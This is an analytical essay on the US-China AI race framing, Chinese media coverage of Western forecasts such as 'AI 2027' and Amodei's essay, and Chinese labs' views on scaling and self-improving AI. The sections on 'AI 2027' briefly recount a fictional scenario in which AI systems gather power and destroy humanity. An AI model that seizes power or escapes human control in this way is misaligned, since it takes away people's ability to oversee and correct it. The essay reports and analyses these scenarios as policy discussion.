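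Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also make the race self-defeating. If both governments believe that the winner could disarm the loser, the one that is behind has a strong reason to sabotage or attack its rival before the rival wins. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research, but they think war would become more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way.

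The sixth premise has its own difficulty, because a lead gives the leader only the chance to be careful. Aschenbrenner wanted a two-year lead because he thought two months would leave America no margin for safety. America could then use part of the lead to pause for perhaps six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion. He dismissed an early treaty as "fanciful" because both countries would be too tempted to break it. Amodei's September plan to use some of America's lead on safety is similar. But Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration, which seeks "global AI dominance", has shown little interest in whether a superintelligence would share human goals.

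### Who benefits

Participants on both sides have interests in the argument. Transformer supplies most of the details in this table, including those about its own funding.

| Participant | Position | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | America must prevail over Chinese AI | Used China to support every request in its comments on the Action Plan, including faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules |
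| Scale AI | Told Trump in a newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War" | Received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | The free world must reach superintelligence first | Runs a fund of more than $1.5 billion, invested mainly in energy, chips and data centres |
| Anthropic | Democracies must keep their lead, and chip controls are essential | Competes with Chinese developers |
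| Nvidia | Export controls are misguided | Sells chips |
| Concordia AI | The race framing crowds out useful cooperation | Works to connect Chinese and foreign safety experts |
| Transformer | Silicon Valley has overstated the race | Coefficient Giving is its main funder and also funds the centre where the article's author is a resident |

The companies have repeatedly lobbied against regulation by arguing that it would help China. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests for powerful models, said that it would "let China take the lead on AI." But Anthropic uses the threat of Chinese competition to argue for chip controls, while Trump's advisers have used it to argue for the opposite, selling American technology as widely as possible.

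People have also moved between government and industry, as Chhabra did when he went from the Biden White House to Anthropic. Testifying for Anthropic in December 2025, he told senators that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough to extend America's lead. He knows the subject unusually well from his work on the controls, and his employer would benefit if senators took his advice.

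Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has funded Transformer as well as CSET and RAND, two of the institutions that the article credits with shaping Biden's policy. It also once gave OpenAI $30 million, and its former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. The foundation has paid for both the criticism and some of the work being criticized, so its money is a poor explanation for the article's conclusion. But it has long wanted to persuade governments to take catastrophic risk seriously, and the article supports that aim.

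### Can the story make itself true?

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the fiction of an AGI race dangerous because it could become self-fulfilling. In this account, American leaders declare a race for dominance and restrict China accordingly. Chinese officials conclude that caution would mean accepting permanent inferiority. Advisers who want safeguards lose influence, and the government puts more money into AGI. Americans then cite that spending as proof they were right.

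The best-known evidence comes from Shanghai, where Samm Sacks of New America was attending the World AI Conference in July 2025 when Washington released the Action Plan. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

The remark is believable, but it is one unnamed person's comment, passed on by an American who opposes the race framing. The speaker also had a reason to encourage a visitor to change the tone in Washington. Chinese advocates of safeguards seem to have done better after the Action Plan than before it. Within 17 months of the plan, *People's Daily* had printed Zeng Yi's case for slowing down, regulators had extended their risk framework to self-improving AI, and *Qiushi* had warned about threats to human survival. The Shanghai story is not enough to establish whether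 they would have achieved more without the plan.

The evidence that American restrictions change what China does is better than the evidence that American words do. The Kent Clark Center, which polls leading economists, asked whether controls on advanced chip technology would substantially raise China's presence in the industry over ten years. Weighted by the economists' confidence, 63 per cent agreed and 4 per cent disagreed. One of them, Pinelopi Goldberg, also said her research had convinced her that past controls had slowed China down. Both can be true, because a country may lose several years and then build its own supply. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which harsher American measures push China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan.

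A government that lost its supply of foreign chips would want to make its own even if no American had ever mentioned AGI. To show that the race story itself had an effect, a researcher would need to find a Chinese decision that changed soon after an American statement, at a time when Washington had not also imposed new restrictions. Several people involved in the decision would have to cite the statement as a reason in separate interviews. A draft safety rule that officials weakened after July 2025, or a new state programme that pooled computing power for AGI, would be particularly good evidence.

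The policy texts that followed the Action Plan do not provide this. The AI+ plan came too soon to be a fair test, because its drafters had probably finished most of it by July. The cautious mention of 通用人工智能 (AGI or general-purpose AI) in the five-year plan of March 2026 gives no sign that the planners were responding to Washington.

The effect on Americans is easier to document. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter in The Straits Times, cites a study which found that negative portrayals of an adversary make the public less willing to cooperate with it against common threats. The letter notes that the study covered public opinion and not leaders' decisions. Washington has also cut some of the contacts that would help it learn what Chinese researchers want. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, the international network of AI safety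 institutes excluded Chinese institutions, and the United States put the Beijing Academy of AI, whose chairman had signed the 2023 pause letter, on its Entity List.

Still, race language has not ruled out negotiation. jacquesthibs reports that after meeting Xi in November 2026, Trump said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. Bessent, who had described the consequences of losing to China in absolute terms, said the two leaders also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions.

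## What Chinese readers are told of Western forecasts

Western forecasts of superintelligence can reach Chinese readers within a day, but Chinese coverage often leaves out the American story of a race with China. Two studies have compared such forecasts with their Chinese coverage. A group of researchers posted the first, *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, on the forum LessWrong in April 2025. A year later, Duff (2026) examined the coverage of four essays in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*. Calvin Duff, a British diplomat who learned to read Chinese for a posting in Hong Kong, did the work during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

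### "AI 2027" without China

On 3 April 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes step by step how superintelligence might arrive. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research. China gathers its AI work around a company called DeepCent and steals an American model. Each country cuts corners on safety for fear of the other. In one ending, AI wipes out humanity with a biological weapon. In the other, an American committee gets its superintelligence under control just in time, and the main remaining obstacle is a Chinese superintelligence that nobody controls. According to a summary by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, the United States gives that system resources in deep space in exchange for its cooperation.

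The LessWrong researchers searched Chinese news sites, video platforms, forums and blogs, and described nine items, nearly all from 4 to 7 April. The most prominent was by AI Era (新智元), a WeChat account with millions of followers. Its article appeared within a day of the scenario, and both Sina Finance and The Paper, a state-run news site, republished it. It gave readers this timeline:

| Date | Event in AI Era's version |
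|---|---|
| Late 2025 | The most expensive AI yet appears, and computing power reaches 10^27 operations |
| Early 2026 | AI automates programming |
| Late 2026 | AI takes over some jobs |
| March 2027 | A breakthrough in algorithms produces "Agent-2" |
| June 2027 | AI learns to improve itself and catches up with human researchers |
| July 2027 | AGI arrives |
| September 2027 | "Agent-4" overtakes human AI researchers |
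| December 2027 | "Agent-5" is gathering power, and people have a few months of control left |

This account of the scenario leaves out China, although rivalry with China is the scenario's main explanation for why nobody slows down. Without a rival, AI seems to speed up by itself, and a reader could easily conclude that the danger is purely technical.

AI Era's staff probably knew what they were leaving out. Their article quotes Kevin Roose of The New York Times as a critic of the forecast, and his column, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), opens with Chinese spies who have stolen America's AI secrets. AI Era did not soften the danger itself, telling readers that Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 70 per cent.

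Less prominent writers often kept more of the plot. A post on the programmers' site Juejin, titled "AI 2027: A Science Fiction Article", covered the race, the theft and even Taiwan, and had 24 views two weeks later. The blogger Liu Wei, who may not live in China, also described the theft, but called China "East Big" (东大). Another blogger, on Tencent News, kept the scenario's mid-2026 entry, in which China wakes up to AGI, and joked that China had woken up ahead of schedule, but he left out the rest of the rivalry.

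The liveliest discussion was on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where a thread about the forecast had 155,480 views and at least 36 replies. Many commenters had evidently read the English original. They argued about chip controls, how hard it would be to align AI with human goals, and whether the authors were really trying to influence American policy. Several complained of bias against China. One asked why former OpenAI staff hated China when, by that user's figure, 28 per cent of the company were Chinese immigrants.

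The researchers found only one full Chinese translation, which was credited to Google's Gemini 2.5 model and had 105 views. They report the same view count for a video walkthrough on the platform Bilibili, so the two may be the same item. If so, the translation was not quite complete, because the video skips the ending in which humanity dies.

### The 76-page report

*AI 2027* is 71 pages long. AI Era's headline called it a 76-page report, and several other Chinese items gave the same wrong number. This shared mistake is good evidence of copying, because independent errors are unlikely to produce the same number.

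Suppose one writer in 20 gets the length of a report wrong, and one in ten of those writers prints "76". A writer working alone will then print "76" about once in 200 times, and two writers working separately will both print it about once in 40,000 times (200 × 200). If the second writer copies the first, both will print it about once in 200 times. Copying therefore makes the match 200 times more likely. These numbers are invented, but any sensible ones lead to the same conclusion.

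If both had correctly printed "71", the match would have been almost no evidence, since either could have taken the number directly from the report. Scholars rely on shared errors for the same reason when they work out which medieval manuscripts were copied from which.

AI Era published the mistaken count of 76 pages on 4 April, and a small site called Yumiok gave the same number on 6 April in a post that also left out China. The LessWrong researchers think Yumiok probably took the number from the mainstream coverage. The shared mistake does not prove that either copied the other, because both writers could have used a third source or an early file that had 76 pages.

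If Yumiok's writer never opened the original, then AI Era chose to leave out the Chinese plot and Yumiok repeated the omission. In that case, the nine items may represent only four or five separate readings of the scenario, and one editor's caution can be mistaken for common practice across the Chinese internet.

### Four essays and 61 sources

Duff's larger collection has the same weakness, because mainstream sites regularly republish AI Era and a similar WeChat account, Synced (机器之心). He considers these two accounts the best of the Chinese sources. His 61 sources, all from mainland China, divide as follows:

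| Essay | Main argument | Chinese articles | Estimated readership |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" (2024) | America must reach superintelligence first | 13 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) | Rival states can deter one another from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "AI 2027" (2025) | A race between the United States and China could end in disaster | Over 20 | Over 1 million |
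| "The Adolescence of Technology" (2026) | Powerful AI may be close, and there are ways to defend against its main risks | Over 20 | Over 1 million |

Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" had a second wave of Chinese coverage about a year after it came out, prompted by his hedge fund's returns. "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, attracted the least attention.

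Duff classed 85 per cent of the sources as neutral, meaning that they took no position on what they reported. He describes the general pattern as serious and sympathetic engagement. That may be fair to the best articles, but the percentage does not establish it, because a neutral summary can come from an editor who was impressed or from one who only needed to fill a page. The coding was also one person's judgement, and a Zhihu thread in which dozens of users argue is hard to put in a single category.

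All four essays treat competition between the United States and China as a central theme, but only 43 per cent of the sources mentioned it, and most of those did so only in passing. The share was 60 per cent among sources discussing "AI 2027" (roughly a dozen articles) and 18 per cent among those discussing "The Adolescence of Technology" (roughly four). The gap is too large to dismiss as chance if the articles were independent, but some of them were probably copies.

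Differences between the essays may explain the gap. China is part of the plot of "AI 2027", so it is hard to leave out of a retelling, and the Chinese rival is a fictional company in an imagined future. In "The Adolescence of Technology", Dario Amodei of Anthropic names the Chinese Communist Party as a present danger, mostly in one section that an editor can trim.

### What happened to Amodei's essay

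AI Era summarised Amodei's essay the day after it appeared in January 2026. The summary compared the power of AI to a sword of Damocles hanging over humanity and called Amodei "gentle and elegant". It gave little sign that he was one of the best-known supporters of American chip controls.

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* says that the Chinese Communist Party has the clearest path to an "AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare". American coverage reported his criticism of China. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), for example, quoted his description of the country as an autocracy with a high-tech surveillance state. Some Chinese versions did not name the Party. A headhunting firm's translation replaced it with "large state entities". A separate summary used Amodei's own subheading, "misuse for seizing power", without saying whose misuse he meant.

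Duff reports that the nearly complete translation by Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), a large financial news site, omitted only the paragraph on the Party. An English version on a brokerage app, Wallstreetcn's *Human civilization faces the most severe test! Anthropic CEO warns* (2026), has several more cuts, though the app may have made some of them.

Wallstreetcn reversed Amodei's meaning with one cut. He lists the governments and companies that worry him "in order of severity", starting with the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI. Wallstreetcn removed the Party but kept the ranking, so its readers were told that the head of an American AI company considers democracies the most serious danger.

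Other cuts left visible gaps. Amodei describes autonomous weapons, surveillance and propaganda as tools of autocracy, and adds that AI could also plan how best to use "the three strategies above". The translation omits the item on surveillance but still refers to three strategies. It also omits his statement that America should not sell chips to the Party, then refers a few lines later to "this sale" without having mentioned one.

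Yet readers could still find Amodei's claims that China was several years behind in producing advanced chips, that there was no reason to give "their AI industry" a boost, and that democracies should help defend Taiwan. They could even read that dictatorship might become unacceptable once powerful AI existed. A remark about TikTok was cut, but an editor who wanted to protect the Party from Amodei's argument would surely have cut the sentence about dictatorship first.

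Nearly all the missing or altered passages in this part of the essay contained the Party's name or the word "totalitarian". The editor seems to have looked for dangerous words and paid little attention to the ideas. The editing was probably also hasty, since a clause about the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution is missing for no obvious political reason.

An attentive reader of the translation could work out which country Amodei meant. Someone who read only the summaries would have seen him as a thoughtful engineer worried about technology. When *Global Times* accused him in September of wanting to hold China back, those readers could not have known from the summaries that he had said much of this openly in January.

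### A small audience or a million readers

The LessWrong researchers described engagement with "AI 2027" as low "across the board". Duff estimated that more than a million people had read about it. Both can be roughly right, because the researchers judged individual posts and Duff added posts together.

Several of the nine items in the LessWrong study had tiny audiences. For example, 46 minutes of a subtitled interview with two of the scenario's authors got 844 views. The researchers did not know how many people had read AI Era's article on Sina Finance or The Paper, the two outlets most likely to have drawn many readers. Even without those figures, the Zhihu thread, with 155,480 views, was an exception to their summary.

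Duff collected his sources about a year later and included more large outlets. Most of his sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more. About 20 articles would need to average 50,000 views each to reach a million, which is possible if a few popular ones account for most of the total. The extra year explains less. Zhihu threads on "AI 2027" had nearly 200,000 views by the time he counted, so most of that audience had arrived in the first few weeks.

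Page views also overstate the number of readers, since one person may open several articles without finishing any. Even a million readers would be only about one in a thousand of China's internet users. The original English website had about a million visitors in its first few weeks, so the Chinese audience was respectable for a long document about computer science, but the document came nowhere near starting a national debate.

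### Who removed China, and why?

Both studies support self-censorship as the main explanation. Writers in China can lose their accounts for political mistakes, and they know without being told that naming the Party in an article about totalitarianism is risky. The Juejin writer's "science fiction" label and Liu Wei's nickname for China look like precautions, though the nickname is also common online slang. The pattern in Wallstreetcn's translation fits this explanation best.

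Duff also thinks that editors were following their readers' interests. A technology site's audience may prefer new AI models to diplomacy, which could help explain why so few people wrote about "Superintelligence Strategy". One commenter on the LessWrong study had summarised "AI 2027" for *Business Weekly* in Taiwan, where mainland censors have no power. The column included a warning about governments and companies racing to outpace competitors but left out Chinese spies and a Chinese superintelligence, which suggests that short summaries can lose such details without censorship.

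Audience taste cannot explain Wallstreetcn's cuts, however, because people willing to read a translation of a 19,000-word essay do not need one paragraph cut for them. That explanation does not fit Zhihu either, where users argued about the rivalry at length as soon as they could.

The evidence for direct instructions is weaker. "AI 2027" imagines a coup against the Party, yet it was still accessible in China without special software when the LessWrong researchers checked. Duff found all four essays accessible a year later. Zhihu promoted its thread to a list of trending posts. A central order to suppress the subject would probably have produced more uniform results. But the authorities may have given guidance to particular outlets, which neither study could have detected.

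The researchers also proposed using censorship as a signal of whether Beijing had come to see AGI as a matter of national security. If it had, they expected it to block foreign forecasts more consistently, tighten control of domestic discussion, and publish its own approved messages about China's AI abilities. The idea is clever but hard to use, because a website might remain accessible for too many reasons. One commenter pointed out that the censors might not have noticed it. Another suggested that the censors could distinguish predicting a disaster from advocating one, and that the Party might find the prediction useful.

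Duff concluded in May 2026 that China had no coherent, state-led narrative about transformative AI. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* makes the related point that experts have considerable leeway on a subject until the leadership settles its view. Official media became much more vocal about Amodei in September, so Duff's conclusion may describe a period that was already ending.

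Chinese summaries that left out the theft may have helped the safety argument by giving readers one less reason to dismiss the warning about losing control of AI. One reader of the LessWrong study thought that the repeated references to Chinese theft made "AI 2027" sound like more anti-China noise, which would put Chinese readers off the rest. The complaints on Zhihu support this. But the omission also left readers less able to judge the proposed remedy, since several of these authors want America to stay ahead of China while it makes AI safe.

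### What the studies cannot measure

Neither study establishes what Chinese officials read. Leaders get much of their information from internal bulletins and briefings that the public never sees, and an official who follows AI may read English or have staff who do. These officials could have known Amodei's opinion of the Party on the day he published it. The Chinese public got a version that said less about the race, but the version officials read was not necessarily milder.

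Popularity may also be a poor guide to official interest. Only six articles covered "Superintelligence Strategy", but one came from a state-backed think tank. The only other state-affiliated coverage Duff found came from The Paper, which covered "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay. A single think-tank article could matter more to policy than the roughly 280,000 views that discussion of Amodei's essay received on Zhihu.

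Duff suggests, based on Sheehan's account of how Chinese regulators absorb foreign debates, that writers at AI Era and Synced may influence policymakers and employees of leading Chinese AI companies. This is a reasonable guess, but his data contain only articles and view counts, and don't show who the readers were or whether any of them changed their minds. The LessWrong study has the same limit. As one commenter noticed, low public interest could mean that all of China was ignoring the danger, or that the leadership was discussing it in private.

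Interviews with policy advisers would help, as would a search of Chinese think-tank reports for references to the four essays. A researcher could also check whether official reports repeat the Chinese media's mistakes. If an official report described "AI 2027" as 76 pages long, its drafters would probably have learned of the forecast from AI Era or one of its imitators.

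## Whether Chinese officials and scientists expect AGI from scaling

Western forecasters who expect AGI from scaling usually claim that larger models will keep improving, that the improvement will lead to AGI, and that it will do so within a few years. China's leading laboratories mostly accept the first claim, and some of their heads accept the second. Many senior scientists think AI will also need experience of the physical world. The leadership has put AGI into a national plan without setting a date for it or committing to scaling.

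### The leadership's plans

The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 includes an instruction to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", as translated by Qian in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. The instruction follows a list of technologies to encourage, including AI agents, "embodied" AI (robots and other machines that act in the world) and "swarm intelligence" (many agents working together). The passage does not mention scaling.

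Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, thinks 通用人工智能 in the plan means AGI and not merely "general-purpose AI". The plan's next sentence deals with "general-purpose large models" (通用大模型), so the drafters apparently meant something else by 通用人工智能. This is a good argument, but it does not show that they expect AGI soon. Qian also notes that the plan's executive summary does not mention AGI. AI as a whole has become much more important to the planners. In DigiChina's forum, Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the 2021 plan.

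The State Council's AI+ plan of August 2025 does not mention AGI, but it sets numerical targets for adoption. It wants new smart devices, AI agents and similar products to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Beijing can hold local officials to these percentages much more easily than to an instruction to explore pathways. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes regional leaders whose superiors assess them on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. Officials assessed this way have more reason to put robots in factories than to fund a very large training run.

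The Politburo first mentioned AGI in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, but very little came of it. ChinaTalk described the response in a debate it staged in early 2025 between an imaginary believer and an imaginary sceptic. An article in *People's Daily* explained AGI as AI that can do many tasks, and said it was at an early stage. The industry ministry then included AGI in a funding round with humanoid robots and the metaverse. The projects were to set up data centres with 1,024 advanced chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

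### Has AGI become central to Beijing's strategy?

In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that Beijing treats advanced research and wide adoption as parts of one project. In his account, adoption brings in money and political support that help sustain the research, and the research frees China from dependence on foreign technology. He believes that observers who call China's policy practical and application-first have missed its purpose.

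Johnson traces the goal of AGI back to the 2017 AI plan, which listed mathematical models and theory of "general artificial intelligence" among its research topics. In 2020 the Beijing city government and two ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence under Zhu Songchun. Anhui province and Inner Mongolia held AGI competitions in 2023. In April 2025 Shanghai named five branches of AGI research, and that month Xi told the Politburo to seize the initiative in AI. Johnson thinks AGI became a goal of national modernisation with the AI+ plan, which sets milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

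Johnson's evidence is good for the cities and provinces. Beijing's municipal measures of May 2023 called for "exploring new paths toward AGI", nearly the wording the national plan used three years later. Qian finds that the plan likely borrowed from scientists too. Zhang Ya-Qin spoke about swarms of agents in a 2025 speech on AGI, and Zhou Bowen had proposed combining general and specialist models in 2024. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor who sees AGI as machines that can act in the physical and social world, briefed the Politburo. Similar phrases are weak evidence of who influenced whom, but the briefing was direct contact, and the plan appeared within a year.

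His case is much weaker for the central government. The AI+ plan, which he says made AGI a national goal, does not use the term, so he has to infer the goal from the plan's references to agents and large models. By that method, almost any policy on modern AI would count as pursuing AGI. He also treats the ambitions of Alibaba's chief executive as a sign of what the Party-state believes. Still, the Five-Year Plan adopted the term five months after his article, as a reader who trusted him might have predicted.

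Kyle Chan of Brookings draws the opposite conclusion from the same policies. He finds that Chinese companies, apart from Alibaba and DeepSeek, seldom discuss AGI as a turning point in history, partly because Beijing steers them towards practical uses. Other Chinese experts support his reading. Qian quotes Gong Ke, who heads an institute that studies China's AI strategy, as saying that bringing practical AI to everyone matters more to China than the "grand narrative" of AGI. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, has made a similar point.

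Chan describes the central government's priorities more accurately than Johnson does, because the government has attached targets and money to AI adoption. Johnson is right that the state also funds AGI research and that a country can do both. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", which fits the texts better than either account. None of the texts shows that the leadership has accepted an American timetable for AGI.

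### What the laboratories say

Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, made the boldest public statement in September 2025, when he called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. But he doubted that AI could get there on existing data, which contains only what people have already expressed. According to Qian, he expects AI to learn from increasing contact with the physical world, and eventually to improve its own training systems and design. Wu has commercial reasons for optimism. Alibaba rents out computing power, and earlier that year he had argued that AGI would create the world's largest industry because wages make up half of global output.

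Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek came closer to the American view in leaked remarks to investors in May 2026. The Chinese outlet Elsewhere collected 52 remarks from the meeting in *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026) ("What did Liang Wenfeng say at the four-hour investor meeting?"). "We believe in scaling," he reportedly said, adding that only a lack of resources kept DeepSeek's models from being larger. He compared the route to AGI to a staircase, where the step for 2025 was training models to reason in stages and the step for 2026 was agents. The next step would be continual learning, which would let a model learn a job as a new employee does. After that he expected a "gradual singularity", in which AI could do everything people can, including develop better AI. He expected robots to come last.

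DeepSeek has not confirmed these remarks (Feng, 2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*), and Elsewhere says its wording may differ slightly from the original. The remarks are probably accurate in substance. A month before the leak, Jiang (2026) wrote in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang had repeatedly told investors he was committed to AGI. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) reports that a Chinese newspaper obtained a record of the meeting and checked it with an institution involved in the investment. Some details remain uncertain. In the leaked remarks, Liang dismisses the ability to handle images and sound as a mere component, but Graylin and colleagues heard in July that DeepSeek considers it a prerequisite for AGI.

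Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, has gone furthest in adopting the American idea of AI that improves itself. In September 2026 its co-founder Tang Jie announced that one of its models had helped to rewrite the software that runs it, and had tripled the system's output in two weeks. AI普瑞斯's report on his post, *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) ("Tang Jie posts: Zhipu has achieved the smallest loop of recursive self-improvement"), explains that a test of the whole system took hours and showed only that something had become slower. Engineers therefore built small, quick tests that showed the AI agents which part was at fault. One agent found why data transfers were holding up other work, and cut the time lost from over 30 per cent to under 1 per cent.

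Tang said that Zhipu was still "far from" full self-improvement. People set the goals, design the tests and review every risky change. Making a model run faster does not make it more intelligent, although it frees chips that could help train the next one. Zhipu's spending plans are more informative than this one result. A week earlier, the company had raised 33.5 billion yuan and assigned 60 per cent of it, about 20 billion yuan, to self-improvement. It wants each generation of its models to produce training data, tasks and better software for the next. In November, Tang called this a critical route to AGI and warned of new risks to human oversight (Li, 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits*).

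Tencent has recently spoken about scale but not self-improvement. In an online Q&A on 21 November, a developer asked its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, why Tencent's models had stayed at about 700 billion parameters while competitors were moving towards 3 or even 5 trillion. Yao replied that a well-made smaller model can beat a larger one, but that Tencent's next model would be significantly bigger. The outlet 硅星人, in *姚顺雨在混元的取舍* (2026) ("Yao Shunyu's trade-offs at Hunyuan"), connects his belief in scale to an early failure. He had tried to train a small model on a method for making models reason and act, with poor results, and later realised that the model's size might have been the problem.

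Tencent's management had said three days earlier that newly tightened restrictions on advanced computing would affect everyone in China and might delay its next model. 硅星人 concludes that nobody outside Tencent can tell to what extent its models are small by choice. Yao had given a commercial reason for small models in June, saying that one able to do valuable work might be worth more in China than a slight improvement in a large model.

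### A borrowed term, and work that came before it

Qian warned earlier in 2026 that Westerners who look for American terms will miss what Chinese laboratories are doing. The developer MiniMax reported in February that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute said that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, and that it fed records of its agents' work directly back into training. Neither organisation used the term "recursive self-improvement". The institute described its research in the language of the AI+ plan, which suited its sponsors better.

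Chinese discussion of self-improving AI spread within months. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese developers were beginning to discuss it, just after Anthropic had said it was getting closer to such systems. Xiaomi's lead model developer, Luo Fuli, had told a state-backed technology forum in March that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend of the next year. By September the idea was popular enough for 爱范儿's *号称人类造的最后一个AI要来了，刷屏全网的RSI是什么* (2026) ("The supposed last AI built by humans is coming: what is RSI?") to explain it to general readers. The article describes a five-level scale of self-improvement by researchers at Chinese universities and ByteDance, and raises the question of whether the talk is partly a business built on panic. A researcher interviewed in 钛媒体's *RSI概念过热，一线学者：有炒作成分* ("The RSI idea is overheated") thought there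 was some hype.

The term clearly came from abroad, but it is harder to tell whether the work did, since any software company would like its model to write code and make its servers cheaper to run. Zhipu's decision to reserve most of a funding round for self-improvement is the best candidate for adoption in the strict sense, because it commits a large sum to a specific goal. But investors had just watched Anthropic make a lot of money from AI that writes code, so Zhipu had a reason to follow that did not depend on anyone's forecast of AGI.

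### Money and computing power

Chinese laboratories that believe in scaling can do much less of it than their American competitors. The figures below come from Brookings, ChinaTalk, Graylin and colleagues, and 36氪's *智谱创始人唐杰发内部信：“GLM时刻”之后，什么是更重要的事* (2026) ("Zhipu founder Tang Jie's internal letter").

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $650 billion on AI in 2026 by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) over three years by Alibaba, announced in early 2025 |
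| Yearly revenue at the current rate | Over $47 billion at Anthropic, June 2026 | 1.7 billion yuan (about $240 million) from Zhipu's model service, March 2026 |
| Chips | Nvidia's Blackwell generation | Huawei's, about two generations behind |

The four American companies are each spending, on average, about nine times as much a year as Alibaba planned to spend. Chinese state funding is large but spread across industries. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan over five years, but that money covers robotics, new materials and several other industries as well as AI.

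The gap in computing power is harder to measure because Chinese companies use foreign chips as well as their own. Graylin and colleagues found that the most advanced Chinese models still rely mainly on Nvidia hardware that developers access through partners abroad. But Chinese chip production is improving. In early 2025, ChinaTalk's sceptic pointed out that nobody in China was building clusters of 100,000 chips. By September 2026, Zhipu was running its models for customers on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips, although running a model is less demanding on a cluster than training a new one.

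### The scientists who want AI to have a body

Zhu Songchun is the best-known Chinese critic of scaling. In a 2017 essay he compared a parrot with a wild crow. With enough training, a parrot can repeat a great deal of speech without knowing what the words refer to. A crow can work out, without being given millions of examples, that passing cars will crack a nut and that a red light makes it safe to collect. Zhu concluded that intelligence means handling many tasks with little data, and that training a system on ever more data makes it a better parrot. His institute in Beijing is now trying to build AI that would learn its own values by living among people and watching them.

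Andrew Yao is sometimes grouped with Zhu, but his objection is milder. He thinks AI needs a body to understand the physical world, and he expects large models to remain the foundation for later advances, including robots, so his view is compatible with wanting the largest model available.

Most of the scientists and executives in Qian's study fall between the two. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, who began studying embodied AI in the 1980s, expects AI to learn first from conversation with people, then from acting in virtual worlds, and finally in the real one. Zhou Bowen also puts physical interaction last. The Beijing Academy of AI emphasises "world models", which predict what will happen next in a scene, much as a language model predicts the next word.

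Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, has described a process in which developers first build a "brain" that understands language and images, then give it hands and feet. The system predicts what an action will do, carries it out, compares the result with the prediction and adjusts itself. Repeated often enough, this would be a kind of self-improvement, but it would be slow, because a robot has to wait for each action to play out physically, whereas a program can test a change to its code in seconds.

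Advocates of giving AI a body reasonably point out that written text contains little information about physical skills, such as how hard to grip an egg. But AI can also get plenty of new experience from software and mathematics, where a computer can give feedback by running a program or checking a proof. Zhipu's agents used this kind of feedback to improve the company's servers. The progress of such agents in 2026 has made it harder to argue that AI must act in the physical world before it can do most intellectual work.

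Part of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of AGI. If AGI means matching people at intellectual work, it may not need a body. But Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese laboratories usually define it as AI "smart enough to do human work", and much human work is physical. Liang made the same point when he told investors that ordinary people need labour, not a computer. A Chinese scientist who says AGI is decades away and an American who expects it in two years could both be right, because the first may be thinking of a machine that can nurse a patient and the second of one that can write software.

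### Do chip shortages shape these beliefs?

Qian suspects that people's theories of AI reflect the resources they have. If a Chinese company accepted the American theory that computing power is decisive, it would also have to accept that it was losing. Under a theory in which AI learns from factories and robots, China has the advantage and its chips have time to improve. She applies the same reasoning to Americans, who have many chips and fewer factories and tend to believe that chips matter most.

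Chip shortages cannot have created these ideas, though they may have helped them attract funding and official attention. Zhang Bo was working on embodied AI decades before the United States restricted any AI chips, and both Zhu's essay and his institute predate the controls of October 2022.

Evidence from the laboratories also counts against this explanation. If a shortage of chips made people doubt scaling, the doubts should be strongest among those who have to train models without enough of them. Liang and Yao Shunyu are in that position, and both believe in scaling. The shortage seems to have affected their designs more than their belief in scaling. DeepSeek's efficient designs, for instance, let it train a larger model with the chips it has.

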